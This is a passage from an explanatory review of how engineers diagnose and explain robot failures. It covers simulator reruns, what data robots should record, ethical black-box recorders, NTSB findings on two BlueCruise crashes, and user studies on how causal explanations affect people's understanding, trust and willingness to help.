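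Suppose an engineer wants to test each of a policy's features as a possible cause while holding each of the others fixed in turn. With only 10,000 features, that would take about 100 million reruns, or more than three years at one per second. Ko suggests using a method such as attribution patching to narrow down which features to hold fixed. But Wulff and Cangelosi found that attribution patching's estimates for π0.5 were almost unrelated to the real effects, so it might leave out the feature that matters.

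Researchers would also struggle to check the results of such a search, because nobody knows which components of an ordinary trained policy caused a given failure. Ko proposes training policies with planted faults and backups, so that researchers know the right answer. As with planted failures in recordings, a method could do well on these faults and still miss natural ones.

This approach requires the engineer to reproduce the failure in a simulator. She needs the starting situation, the instruction and any random numbers the policy used. The simulated physics must also be close enough to the workshop's that the unchanged policy fails in the same way. If the unchanged policy succeeds in the simulator, she has no failure on which to test a cause.

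## What a robot must record to explain a failure later

Rerunning a failed attempt in a simulator, like other ways of finding a cause, requires data that the robot saved before anybody knew the attempt would fail. If the gearbox robot did not record where the bin was, nobody can measure the bin's position after the coworker has put it back. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the robot will store, and the right choice depends on which causes an engineer will later want to tell apart.

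### Records that separate causes

The table below lists nine causes of failure, the minimum a robot would have to store to identify each, and a rival cause that the record helps to exclude. It draws on the cases and experiments described so far and is not a published standard. Every record also needs a time stamp.

| Cause | Minimum record | Rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Object absent | Expected contents of the bin, its measured weight, camera image | View blocked |
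| Object moved | Object's position at detection and again just before the grasp | Sensor miscalibrated |
| View blocked | Camera image, distance to the nearest surface in front of the lens | Object absent |
| Out of reach | Target position, arm's limits, planner's reason for rejecting the path | Path blocked |
| Grip slipped | Gripper opening and force throughout the lift, commanded force | Grasp missed from the start |
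| Sensor miscalibrated | Calibration values in use, measured position of a marker whose true position is known | Object moved |
| Wrong belief | What the software believed, since when and from which source; a reading that contradicts it | Wrong plan |
| Wrong plan | Goal, plan, planner version, beliefs the planner used | Wrong belief |
| Fault in the policy | Model version, exact inputs, random seed, commanded and actual movements | Arm did not follow its commands |

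Many of these entries pair what the robot expected or commanded with what it measured. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a log of this kind for an AI agent that writes and revises robot programs. For each movement, the log records whether the hand reached its target and how far from the target it stopped. For each grasp, it records how far the jaws were open and which visible surfaces were near the fingers' path. The log keeps these observations separate from the diagnosis that the software derives from them, so an engineer who doubts the diagnosis can check the measurements.

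A belief is hard to check if the robot does not store its source. Suppose the gearbox robot believed that the bin was full. If the belief came from the camera two seconds earlier, the engineer should examine the camera. If a coworker had entered it that morning, it was probably out of date. *CoreSense* (2026) makes the related point that the large datasets robot researchers now share do not, by their size alone, establish where a piece of evidence came from or resolve conflicts in its timing.

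A stored belief can also show that a machine detected something but misclassified it. In 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, according to Fortune (2019), and then changed its classification several times. It never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. An investigator who knew only that the car had failed to brake might have blamed the sensors.

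### Testing a record before it is needed

Pathak and Krishna, who planted the causes of their simulated failures, show how an engineer can test whether a record contains the cause. They trained a small program to predict the planted cause from one kind of data, such as camera images. They trusted a high score only if it passed three checks:

- The score falls to chance when they shuffle the causes at random.
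- It holds up for camera angles and surroundings that the program never saw in training.
- The attempts used for training and testing come from different simulation runs.

The checks showed that one result was misleading. The robot could fail to place an object in a container because the container was closed, full or out of reach. The program identified the cause from images 99.8% of the time, but only 60.5% of the time when the images came from new camera angles. It had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture, because one of the three causes changed the container's position.

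When the robot could not find an object, images revealed the cause about 91% of the time, and a single picture taken before the attempt worked as well as the whole sequence. When an object slipped from the gripper, force readings revealed the cause, but a picture taken before the attempt did no better than chance. An engineer could therefore store one picture for each search and the force readings for each lift.

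Pathak and Krishna also gave six vision-language models the force data as ten lines of text. Four of the models then did better than a program that always names the most common cause. None of the six had done so from images alone. A record can therefore be small and still contain evidence of the cause.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because a better program might find a cause that the first program missed. Pathak and Krishna tried increasingly capable programs until the scores stopped rising, but they do not claim to have proved that the images lack the cause.

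### What a complete video leaves out

Suppose ten cameras film the gearbox robot, and the video shows its gripper closing one centimetre to the left of a screw. The engineer can't tell from the video whether the centimetre mattered, because the fingers may be wide enough to catch a screw that far off. She also can't tell whether the gripper would have been in the right place with the lamp turned off, because the robot never made that attempt.

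To explain a failure, she needs data about the event, knowledge of how conditions affect outcomes, and a way to test an alternative. The video provides only part of the event data, because the cameras do not measure force.

We learn how conditions affect outcomes from many attempts, including successful ones, or from physics. For example, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro estimated success rates from thousands of simulated drops. A recording of one falling cube, however detailed, does not show how likely the cube would have been to stay on if dropped from a lower height.

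To test an alternative, the engineer needs to be able to rerun the software. For the detection software, she needs the same version and settings, and a picture to change. For a neural control policy, she needs the model, its inputs, a simulator and the random seed, which is the number a program starts from when generating random choices. Reusing the seed reproduces those choices, but a rerun can still differ if messages between the robot's programs arrive in a different order.

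A company can lose the ability to run such tests even if it keeps every recording. If an engineer updates the detection software without keeping the old version, the company still has last month's images but can't find out what the old version would have done with a slightly brighter image.

### The cost of storage

A color image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up three bytes per pixel. At 30 images a second, an hour of uncompressed video comes to

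640 × 480 × 3 × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 99.5 billion bytes

or about 100 GB. Now take the position, speed and torque of an arm's seven joints, with 100 readings a second and 8 bytes for each number:

7 × 3 × 8 × 100 × 3,600 ≈ 60 million bytes

An hour of joint readings takes up only 60 MB. A one-terabyte disk holds about ten hours of the video, or nearly two years of continuous joint readings. Recording six force and torque readings from the wrist 1,000 times a second would add only 173 MB an hour. Limited storage is therefore a poor reason to discard joint readings, forces or software versions, and the difficult decisions are mostly about images.

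Real robots often record less than the full video stream. In *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, Han, Allspaw and colleagues (2019) cite a robot called HERB that produced 0.1 GB a minute in normal use and 0.5 GB at its peak, or 6 to 30 GB an hour. Even so, they expect that a robot that records all its raw data will soon fill its storage. If it then replaces old data with new, it may overwrite the part that somebody needs.

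Engineers can save space by compressing the video, which can reduce the 100 GB to around 1 GB by discarding detail that a viewer would hardly notice. But the detection software worked with the original image, and it may have missed the screw because of faint glare along the edge. Compression may remove that glare, so the software may find the screw when the engineer runs it again on the compressed image. She can avoid this by also storing uncompressed copies of the images that the software analysed. At one image per search, a thousand searches take up less than 1 GB.

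The robot can also hold the last minute of video in temporary memory, which takes 1.7 GB, and save it only when an action fails. It then loses evidence of causes more than a minute old, such as bad parking at the start of the task. A misplaced screw may not trigger a recording, because the program finishes without an error. The robot also discards recordings of successful runs, which the engineer needs to learn whether a one-centimetre offset usually matters. It could save a random 1% of these runs in full.

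The smallest record is a summary such as "grasp failed, object slipped". If the software that wrote it was wrong and the robot has deleted the images and force readings, nobody can find the mistake. A summary that lists measurements, as in *Skeptic*, is safer, but it still leaves out whatever its designer did not think to measure.

### Linking explanations to raw data

Han, Allspaw and colleagues propose storing raw sensor data in MongoDB, a database that accepts messages of any structure, and summaries in a relational database, which stores data in tables. Each summary would link to the sensor data behind it. Developers could then search by time or level of detail, which is difficult with the recording files that ROS normally produces.

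If the arm's planner finds no joint positions that put the gripper at its target, the robot would tell a bystander, "I could not reach the object," and tell an expert that no valid solution for the joints exists. Either could ask for more detail by following the links to the stored data.

When the robot deletes one part of a linked record, the system would delete the rest too, so that no explanation outlasts the evidence for it. But deleting the bulky images would then also delete the short summaries, which an engineer could have used to see how often screws had slipped over the past year. The researchers had begun to build the system but gave no test results.

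For analysis after a failure, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording sensor data, without loss if possible, along with the state and settings of the robot's behaviors, its controller variables and its joint positions. It also recommends software that can move back and forth through the recording and reconstruct the scene in 3D. With such software, operators have less need to notice everything during a run, a task the paper describes as stressful.

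### A black box for robots

Aircraft carry flight data recorders, which typically store the last 17 to 25 hours of data, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots in 2017 and called it an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea but noted that researchers still had to determine which data it should record, how often and for how long, and how to protect people's privacy.

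*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. Each record has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the data and used to detect accidental damage. A record can contain commanded and actual motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. The recorder also stores the robot's own clock time, in case it differs from the recorder's. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

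The draft makes nearly all of the useful fields optional. A record of the robot's operation must contain little more than its own size, the time and a checksum, so a recorder that stored no motor positions or decisions could still comply. The draft defines no fields for joint torque, model version or random seed, although manufacturers can add their own.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behavior. Winfield and colleagues also want the recorder to help robots answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?", but they admit the robot would then have to read from it, which breaks the one-way rule. Copying the data to a separate program that writes the explanations might avoid this.

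### A staged accident

To test the recorder, Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident in a mock warehouse (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). A volunteer playing a worker called Paul wore a powered frame that helps its wearer lift heavy loads. In the story, Paul scuffles with a coworker, who falls and hurts his back. Paul later lifts boxes alone, and one falls on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the story, interviewed the people involved and studied the recorded data.

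The recorder stored 12 values once a second. All of them dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power. They were right, but they could not have learned from the zeros that the organisers had disconnected the power.

The investigators were much less certain about the scuffle. Paul denied pushing his coworker, and the data showed no movement of the frame's arms at the time. But a fault had prevented the recorder from storing the signals from the muscle sensors, which the frame uses to detect what its wearer is trying to do. Without these signals, the investigators could not tell whether Paul had pushed the man or the man had tripped.

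Explaining other accidents might require a faster recorder. If a screw slips out of a gripper in a tenth of a second, a recorder that takes one reading a second will usually miss the slip and show only that the screw is gone.

### Two crashes with incomplete records

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, killing three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel, and neither car braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what investigators could and could not learn from the cars' recorders.

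In San Antonio, one recorder stored both that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that it had not requested any braking. The investigators could therefore rule out that the driver had disabled the system, and they concluded that it had not detected a hazard. If the recorder had stored only that the car did not brake, both explanations would have remained possible.

The NTSB concludes that avoiding a stationary car at highway speed in the dark was probably beyond the system's capabilities, but investigators could not tell what its sensors had detected. Another recorder should have stored which sensors detected a vehicle ahead, the confidence of those detections and whether the system classified the vehicle as moving, but it recorded nothing about the crash. The NTSB could not establish why. Ford suggested that the power had failed suddenly, but the car's hazard lights were flashing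 after the crash.

The same car had a camera that monitored the driver. In the last five seconds, its software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and he later told Ford that he had been paying attention to the road. But the recorder had also stored, five times a second, where he was looking. He had looked at the road for about one second in total, in three short glances, and otherwise at the screen in the centre of the car. The investigators could reject the software's rating because the recorder had kept the measurements behind it.

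In Philadelphia, the recorder for BlueCruise worked but stored only the last two seconds before the impact. At first, the system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. It detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before the crash. The investigators wanted to know whether the swerving car had hidden the stopped ones from the Ford's driver until the last moment, but the recording was too short to show when that car changed lanes. At 71 miles per hour, the Ford would travel about 208 feet in two seconds, but on an empty road its driver could have seen the stopped cars from at least 524 feet away.

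The driver-monitoring data from this crash were also ambiguous. They showed the driver looking towards the windshield, but a saved picture showed a rectangular object in her hand. When the investigators asked another driver in a car of the same model to look at a phone on top of the steering wheel, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The recorded gaze could therefore mean that the driver was looking at the road or at a phone, and the investigators needed a working copy of the system to discover this.

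The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's failure to respond. It found that she didn't respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It named her speed and Ford's design of the system as contributing factors. The evidence was enough to support a finding about the driver, although it left the question about the swerving car open.

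### Rules about recording

US rules do not require cars to record how partial automation systems such as BlueCruise operate. Cars that have an event recorder must store basic data such as speed. In 2024, the US road safety regulator increased the required recording period from 5 seconds to 20 and the rate from 2 readings a second to 10. A similar rule for automation data might have made it possible to answer the question about the swerving car. The regulator planned to consider adding such data but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB now recommends that new cars with partial automation record when these systems are available and engaged, what alerts they give and what faults they have.

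The European Union already requires new passenger cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems. According to the NTSB, this requirement effectively covers partial automation, even though the rules do not mention it.

Reporting rules can also depend on recording. US carmakers must report certain crashes in which partial automation was active shortly beforehand, but they can report only crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted about 85% of all reports, and most of its reports came from data its cars had transmitted. The NTSB concludes that the resulting database probably misses many crashes, so a comparison of carmakers would partly measure how well each collects data.

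These rules do not apply to the gearbox robot. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act covers automatic event logging by high-risk AI systems, and Article 73 covers reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Article 12 describes what the logs are for but, for most systems, doesn't list particular readings. A manufacturer could therefore keep extensive logs that omit the force reading needed to tell a slippery screw from a weak grip.

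### Privacy, security and access

A robot that records enough to explain its failures also records the people around it. The gearbox robot's camera would show when the coworker refilled the bin and how often she left her post, and a manager could use the video to monitor her. She might have good reason to object to the camera, even though it would otherwise help her.

An engineer can limit the loss of privacy by choosing which data the robot records. Joint positions and gripper forces reveal little about bystanders, and the robot can crop its images to the bin. Cropping removes evidence of some causes, though. If a coworker leaned on the table and moved the camera, a picture of the bin would show that the view had shifted but not why. The robot could store the wider view for a day and delete it unless somebody reports a failure.

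Consent is another safeguard, but it may leave gaps in the record. Ford requires drivers to agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but lets them withdraw later without losing the system. If drivers who withdraw use BlueCruise differently from those who keep sharing, engineers who study only the shared data may misjudge how often BlueCruise fails.

Security measures can also keep investigators from reading recorded data. The recorders in the two Fords encrypted some of their data, and the investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read it. The NTSB says that without this help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. The company under investigation controlled access to much of the evidence. Manufacturers could instead give an independent body the means to decrypt the data, but this body would then have to guard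 them against theft.

Investigators must also be able to trust that nobody has altered a record. The checksum in the ethical black box would not prove this, because the draft specifies a type that anyone can recompute after changing the data. A digital signature would offer better protection, since nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. Neither method helps if the robot recorded a wrong measurement.

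### Reporting causes in robot research

Researchers who publish a robot's success rate often omit information readers need to understand its failures. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* examined nine groups of methods for transferring skills between robots. For seven of them, the published material did not show how often people had intervened or how often the robot had stopped and recovered. For three, it did not describe the setup or calibration in enough detail. Without a record of interventions, a reader can't tell whether a robot that succeeded nine times out of ten did so on its own or needed a person to straighten the objects between attempts.

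The survey proposes a report card that covers these items and the causes of failures. It sorts the causes into four groups:

- misunderstanding the instruction or the scene
- a mismatch between the data or commands and the robot's interface
- a movement that the new robot's body cannot reproduce
- trouble during execution, such as unstable contact

A failure can have a primary and a secondary cause. If the model correctly predicts how an object should move but a new gripper slips, the primary cause is execution. The secondary cause may be that the model did not account for how differently the new gripper contacts the object.

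These groups let a developer decide which part of the system to examine first. But "the gripper slipped" does not show whether the grip was weak or the object was heavy. Two researchers may also classify the same failure differently. The survey's own coding gives some reason to worry about this, because three researchers independently judged at which stage most work remained when transferring each of 21 methods to a new robot, and all three agreed on only ten of them.

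The survey also recommends recording force, touch and sound during failed attempts. If researchers published these recordings with the model version, calibration values and random seeds, other researchers could check the reported causes instead of having to accept the labels.

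## Whether being told the cause helps people

Suppose the gearbox robot has recorded enough to establish that a box is blocking its camera, and it tells the coworker. She may trust the robot more, understand why it stopped, or make the right repair. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, and a message can improve one without improving the others. For example, a coworker may find a detailed message reassuring but misunderstand it and refill a bin that is already full.

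Most experiments use videos of failures, so participants can say what went wrong but can't fix it.

### Identifying the cause of a failure

Das and colleagues compared five conditions with their simulated kitchen robot. One group received no explanation. The other four received messages that named the failed action, with or without its cause and with or without the last step the robot had completed. When something hid the object from the camera, the messages were:

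| Message contains | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | – |
| Failed action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Failed action and cause | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view." |
| Last step and failed action | The robot "finished scanning objects at its current location" but did not find the one it wanted. |
| Last step, failed action and cause | The previous sentence, plus "because the desired object is hidden from view." |

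Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes even without explanations, since the study was about non-experts. That left 13 to 15 people per condition. Each person first saw six failures without explanations, then 12 more with the messages for their condition, and had to identify the cause and a solution for each. The researchers measured how much each person improved between the two parts.

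Naming the cause helped people identify it. The published test statistics imply that people who heard the cause improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more than those who heard only the failed action, and by about 1.2 more than those who heard nothing. For identifying solutions, hearing the cause was better than hearing nothing by about one standard deviation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over hearing only the failed action. All participants saw their score after each failure, so some may have learned the right solutions without hearing the causes.

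Das and colleagues recommend telling people both the cause and the last completed step. There is less evidence for including the last step, because they report that the full message, with both, did significantly better overall only when compared with no message. It helped people choose solutions mainly for internal faults, such as a controller error, which the images could not show. For visible problems, none of the messages significantly affected which solution people chose.

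Their second study moved the robot to an office and compared three conditions: no explanation, the full scripted message, and sentences from their neural network. Of 45 recruits, 41 remained after the same exclusion. Both messages helped people identify causes. For identifying solutions, the scripted message was significantly better than no explanation, while the network's advantage was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). The network and the script did not differ significantly, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish that they work equally well. Das and colleagues had chosen the best of ten trained networks by its results on these same office failures, which probably made those results better than they would be on new failures.

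LeMasurier and colleagues analyzed answers from 186 people, each of whom watched three videos of the gearbox robot. Across the three videos, each person saw all three staged failures and heard all three kinds of message: that the robot could not complete its task, which action had failed, or which assumption did not hold. After each video, viewers chose the cause from a list. The table gives the share who chose correctly:

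| Failure | No explanation | Failed action | Violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Average | 39% | 45% | 73% |

On average, naming the failed action added about 6 percentage points, and naming the violated assumption added another 28. The gain was smallest for the moved bin, probably because viewers could see the experimenter move it.

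Viewers might have been able to choose the correct answer for the empty bin, "There were no screws in the bin on the table," just by recognising the words, because a message about an empty bin would be worded much the same way. Even so, 27% of those who heard the assumption checker's message thought the bin contained screws that the robot could not detect.

### Separating the cause from its timing

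The program with assumption checkers also spoke earlier than the other two, which waited for an action to fail. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the appropriateness of the timing at 5.5 when the program spoke after a violated assumption and 4.4 when it spoke after a failed action. Speaking earlier may also help viewers understand the cause, since they can easily connect an explanation to somebody moving the bin if they hear it as the bin moves. The study therefore does not separate the benefit of being told the cause from the benefit of being told sooner.

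Researchers could separate the two by adding a fourth program that names the cause but waits until the action has failed.

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) provide some evidence that being told the cause helps people even when the explanation doesn't come earlier. They analyzed 238 sets of responses to videos of a simulated robot inspecting a gas station. After watching the video, participants said what had happened, read the robot's explanation and then answered again. Everyone read the explanation at the same point, so timing could not account for differences between groups.

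When the message named the cause, such as a low battery, participants' answers became significantly more accurate. Naming only the failed action did not improve accuracy, with or without a history of earlier actions. So timing is unlikely to explain all of the gain in understanding that LeMasurier and colleagues found, but it may explain part of it and some of the higher trust ratings.

### When people have to help

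In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had each participant help a real Baxter robot put 16 objects on a shelf over four rounds. The researchers had programmed the robot to fail with nine of the objects. Some did not fit its gripper, some were too heavy to carry, and some belonged on a lower shelf that it could not reach. The analysis covers 55 people who had never physically worked with a robot before.

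Every spoken message asked for help, but the messages differed in detail. An earlier description of the experiment, *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023), gives the wording. For the lower shelf, the robot made these requests:

| Level | Reason given | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | "Place it for me" |
| Medium | The destination is out of reach | "Can you place the object for me?" |
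| High | The robot can carry the object, but the destination is out of reach | Asks the person to put the object on the part of the shelf that the robot cannot reach |

In the first round, everyone who heard the low or high message solved the gripper problem, because "Hand it to me" was enough. With the lower shelf, 2 of 11 people succeeded after the low message and 20 of 33 after the high one. Khanna and colleagues suggest that those who failed knew the robot could not place the object but mistakenly put it on the upper shelf.

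When objects were too heavy, 9 of 11 people succeeded after the low message, 6 of 11 after the medium one and 32 of 33 after the high one. The medium group also took the longest. Khanna and colleagues conclude that extra information can hinder people. However, the low and medium groups differed by only three successes, which is too few to show that giving the reason did any harm.

Most of the benefit may have come from the request. The high message asked people to carry the heavy object and put it on the shelf, while the medium message only asked them to carry it. A participant who heard the medium message knew the reason but might not have known where to put the object. To find out whether the reason itself helps, researchers would have to change only the reason.

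People's satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three levels, even though their success at helping did. An engineer who tested the messages only with a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in success.

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) also measured, through an online game, whether people did what a robot needed. In one task, the player had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak". "Experts" saw the names next to the parts, while "novices" did not. In other tasks, novices lacked the names of rooms or the controls for driving the robot. Both groups received the same requests, written by people who knew what information a listener might lack.

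Experts succeeded in 76% of trials and novices in 48%. With requests written by language models, experts succeeded in 74% and novices in 57.5%. Ekpo and colleagues collected these results separately and do not claim that the models caused the improvement for novices. In the repair task, novices did better when a request described what the part looked like as well as naming it. Similarly, a coworker who hears that the head camera is blocked may not know where it is, so "Something is covering the round lens above my screen" would be easier to act on.

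After some failures, people also need a way to correct the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that if a robot only explains its mistaken belief, the listener may be unable to correct that belief, so the task may still fail. If the gearbox robot wrongly believes that a screw is a shadow, the coworker needs a way to tell it that the object is a screw.

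### Trust after a failure

In LeMasurier and colleagues' study, viewers rated the robot's trustworthiness at 4.5 out of 7 when it named the violated assumption, 4.1 when it named the failed action and 3.7 when it gave no explanation. The first two ratings differ by about a third of a standard deviation. Ratings of the robot's intelligence followed the same pattern. When asked which message they preferred, 127 people chose the one about the assumption, 49 the one about the failed action and seven the one without an explanation. Robb and colleagues also found that trust was highest when the message gave both the cause and the history, and significantly higher than when it named only the failed action or restated the robot's goal.

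An explanation may do less to preserve trust when the failure is serious. Correia and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust*, found that when the consequences of a failure were less severe, a robot could reduce the loss of trust by justifying it. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compares explanations with apologies, denials, compensation and silence, and describes earlier findings on repairing trust as mixed.

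*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) tested people's trust in a robot with bets, which carry a risk that trust ratings do not. After watching the robot move objects, participants bet on either its success or a coin toss, and lost $2 of their pay if they bet wrong. A success right after a failure affected how reliable they thought the robot was as much as a success without any failure, and they came to see the robot as reliable again after every type of failure if it eventually succeeded. The study did not compare explanations, but it suggests that a message could restore trust indirectly by helping somebody get the robot working again.

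More trust isn't always better. In the workshop where an empty bin causes 80% of failures, the coworker might come to trust a robot that always gives the empty bin as the cause, because it is usually right. She may then stop checking, and the other 20% of failures will take her longer to resolve.

### How much detail to give

A coworker who has heard an explanation many times may need only a short reminder. To test this, Khanna and colleagues gave two groups the high-detail message in the first round and reduced the detail later. One group received the low-detail message from the second round on. The other received the medium-detail message, then the low-detail one, and finally only movements, such as a shake of the robot's head, without words.

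Their text and tables disagree about which success rates belong to the third round and which to the fourth. The text fits if the two tables are in the wrong order. On that reading, the results for the lower shelf, with 11 people per group, were:

| Messages over the four rounds | Correct in round 3 | Correct in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 2 | 2 |
| Medium throughout | 4 | 5 |
| High throughout | 8 | 8 |
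| High, then low | 7 | 4 |
| High, medium, low, no words | 5 | 2 |

In the third round, people who had heard the full message earlier did better with the low message than people who had heard only the low message, though the difference in success was not significant. In the fourth round, only two people succeeded without words. A robot could therefore try shortening a familiar message, but it should be ready to repeat the full version.

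Adding a counterfactual may also make an explanation harder to use. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot in the entrance hall of a university building for 32 hours, where it tried to start conversations with people. They tested 92 people who approached it. One group read only what the robot had decided, such as to address Person A. A second group also read the reason, for example that Person A was looking at the robot. A third group read the decision, the reason and a counterfactual, for example that the robot would otherwise have addressed Person B.

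Each participant then predicted what the robot would do in a slightly different situation, scoring 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The average score was 0.06 without a reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with both a reason and the counterfactual. Love and colleagues suggest that the longer message may have overloaded people or led them to think the robot really preferred somebody else.

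Both the gain from the reason and the loss from the counterfactual were significant in the study's statistical model. But with about 31 people per group and a standard deviation of about 0.9, differences of 0.2 could easily arise by chance in a simple comparison of averages. The result needs repeating before engineers rely on it. The study was also about decisions, and a counterfactual about a failure can be more practical. For example, a coworker who hears "If the bin were closer, I could reach it" knows to move the bin.

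A robot can convey some details better by showing them. If the coworker has already moved the bin, she may struggle to picture where it was from a spoken description. Han, Williams and Yanco (2022) argue in *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* that speech alone may not fully convey past behavior when the objects involved are no longer there. Their paper covers how to build a system that replays what the robot did, not whether the system helps people understand failures better.

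Gestures alone are probably not enough to explain a failure. In an in-person experiment, Ngo (2024) had a robot explain four types of failure with head movements, either alone or combined with arm movements, projected images or speech. People preferred speech to the nonverbal explanations.

### Misplaced confidence and wrong causes

Robb and colleagues found that messages listing what the robot had done, without giving the cause, made participants significantly more confident in their diagnoses but no more accurate. Their accuracy may have fallen slightly. In the low-battery example, the robot reported that it had set off, slowed to a stop and been unable to continue. These details described the failure more fully but did not help participants choose between possible causes.

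LeMasurier and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Viewers who heard only the failed action were almost as confident as those who heard the violated assumption (5.7 versus 6.0 out of 7), but only 45% of their answers were correct, compared with 73%.

These studies did not set out to test what happens when a robot confidently names the wrong cause. *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues, 2024) came closest. The researchers showed 74 people videos of a Pepper robot failing at household tasks. The robot then explained each failure through speech, an image of what it had detected and a written plan. In one task, it could not turn on a television because a book partly hid the remote control.

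In the contradictory version, the robot said it could not find the television, but the image showed that the robot had detected it. In another version, the spoken explanation was correct but the image neither supported nor contradicted it. People's judgments of whether the explanations were correct and sufficient differed between the versions, with moderate effects (Cramér's *V* of 0.27 and 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1). The published breakdown by answer does not add up to the overall result for correctness, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the contradiction.

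A contradiction can help if it makes the listener doubt a false explanation. But if the robot only speaks, the listener has nothing to compare the explanation with, and a false cause may lead her to make the wrong repair.

LeMasurier and colleagues' averages give a rough idea of how often a robot has to be right before it should name a cause. Suppose the robot names the right cause with probability *q*, and everybody who hears a wrong cause believes it. Then a fraction 0.73*q* of listeners will diagnose the failure correctly, compared with 0.45 if the robot names only the failed action, so naming a cause is better if *q* is above about 0.6.

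This treats all wrong diagnoses as equally harmful. If a mistake is twice as harmful when the robot's false explanation led to it, naming a cause is better only if

0.27*q* + 2(1 − *q*) < 0.55

which requires *q* to be above about 0.84. The calculation uses figures from three staged failures, so an engineer should measure her own. But it shows why the same diagnostic program may be good enough for a kitting robot and not for one that handles medicine. MIND, the monitor for neural policies, gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, which is below either threshold.

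### Should a robot name only the failed action?

A roboticist could conclude that the robot should say only which action failed. Such a message is short, uses information the program already has, and can't give a false cause. Some evidence supports this view. In Robb and colleagues' study, messages that named only the failed action barely changed participants' confidence, so there was little sign that they misled people into feeling certain. In Khanna and colleagues' study, participants didn't need to be told why the robot wanted an object before handing it over.

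However, people can infer a false cause from a true message. When the bin was empty in LeMasurier and colleagues' study, 52% of viewers who heard only which action had failed thought there were screws in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard no explanation. "I looked for a screw and did not find one" might be less misleading because it does not imply that there was a screw to find, but the study did not test this wording.

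The risk of naming a false cause is a good reason to withhold a guess, but it is not a reason to withhold a cause the robot has established. If a scale shows that the bin is empty, the robot should say so. If the robot can't tell whether the bin is empty or its view is blocked, it can name both possibilities and say which is more likely.

The robots in these experiments never said how sure they were of their explanations, so the results do not show whether people would take a robot's uncertainty seriously. A coworker in a hurry may hear "The bin is probably empty" as "The bin is empty." Researchers could test this by staging failures in which the robot's likely cause is sometimes wrong and counting how often people check it before starting a repair.

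The robot could also begin with a short message and let the coworker ask for more. The short message is enough for somebody who can see the box in front of the camera, and anyone still puzzled can ask why the robot found no screw. This only works if the robot can answer with more than the name of another failed action. Ekpo and colleagues did not allow such questions because they wanted to test the first message on its own. Some of their novices might have succeeded if they could have asked what a Vornak looked like.

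The robot can also ask a coworker a question, such as "Is anything in front of my camera?" She can answer with a glance, and her answer may distinguish two causes that leave identical records. But the question interrupts her work, and someone who reads the log the next day can no longer check what was in front of the camera.
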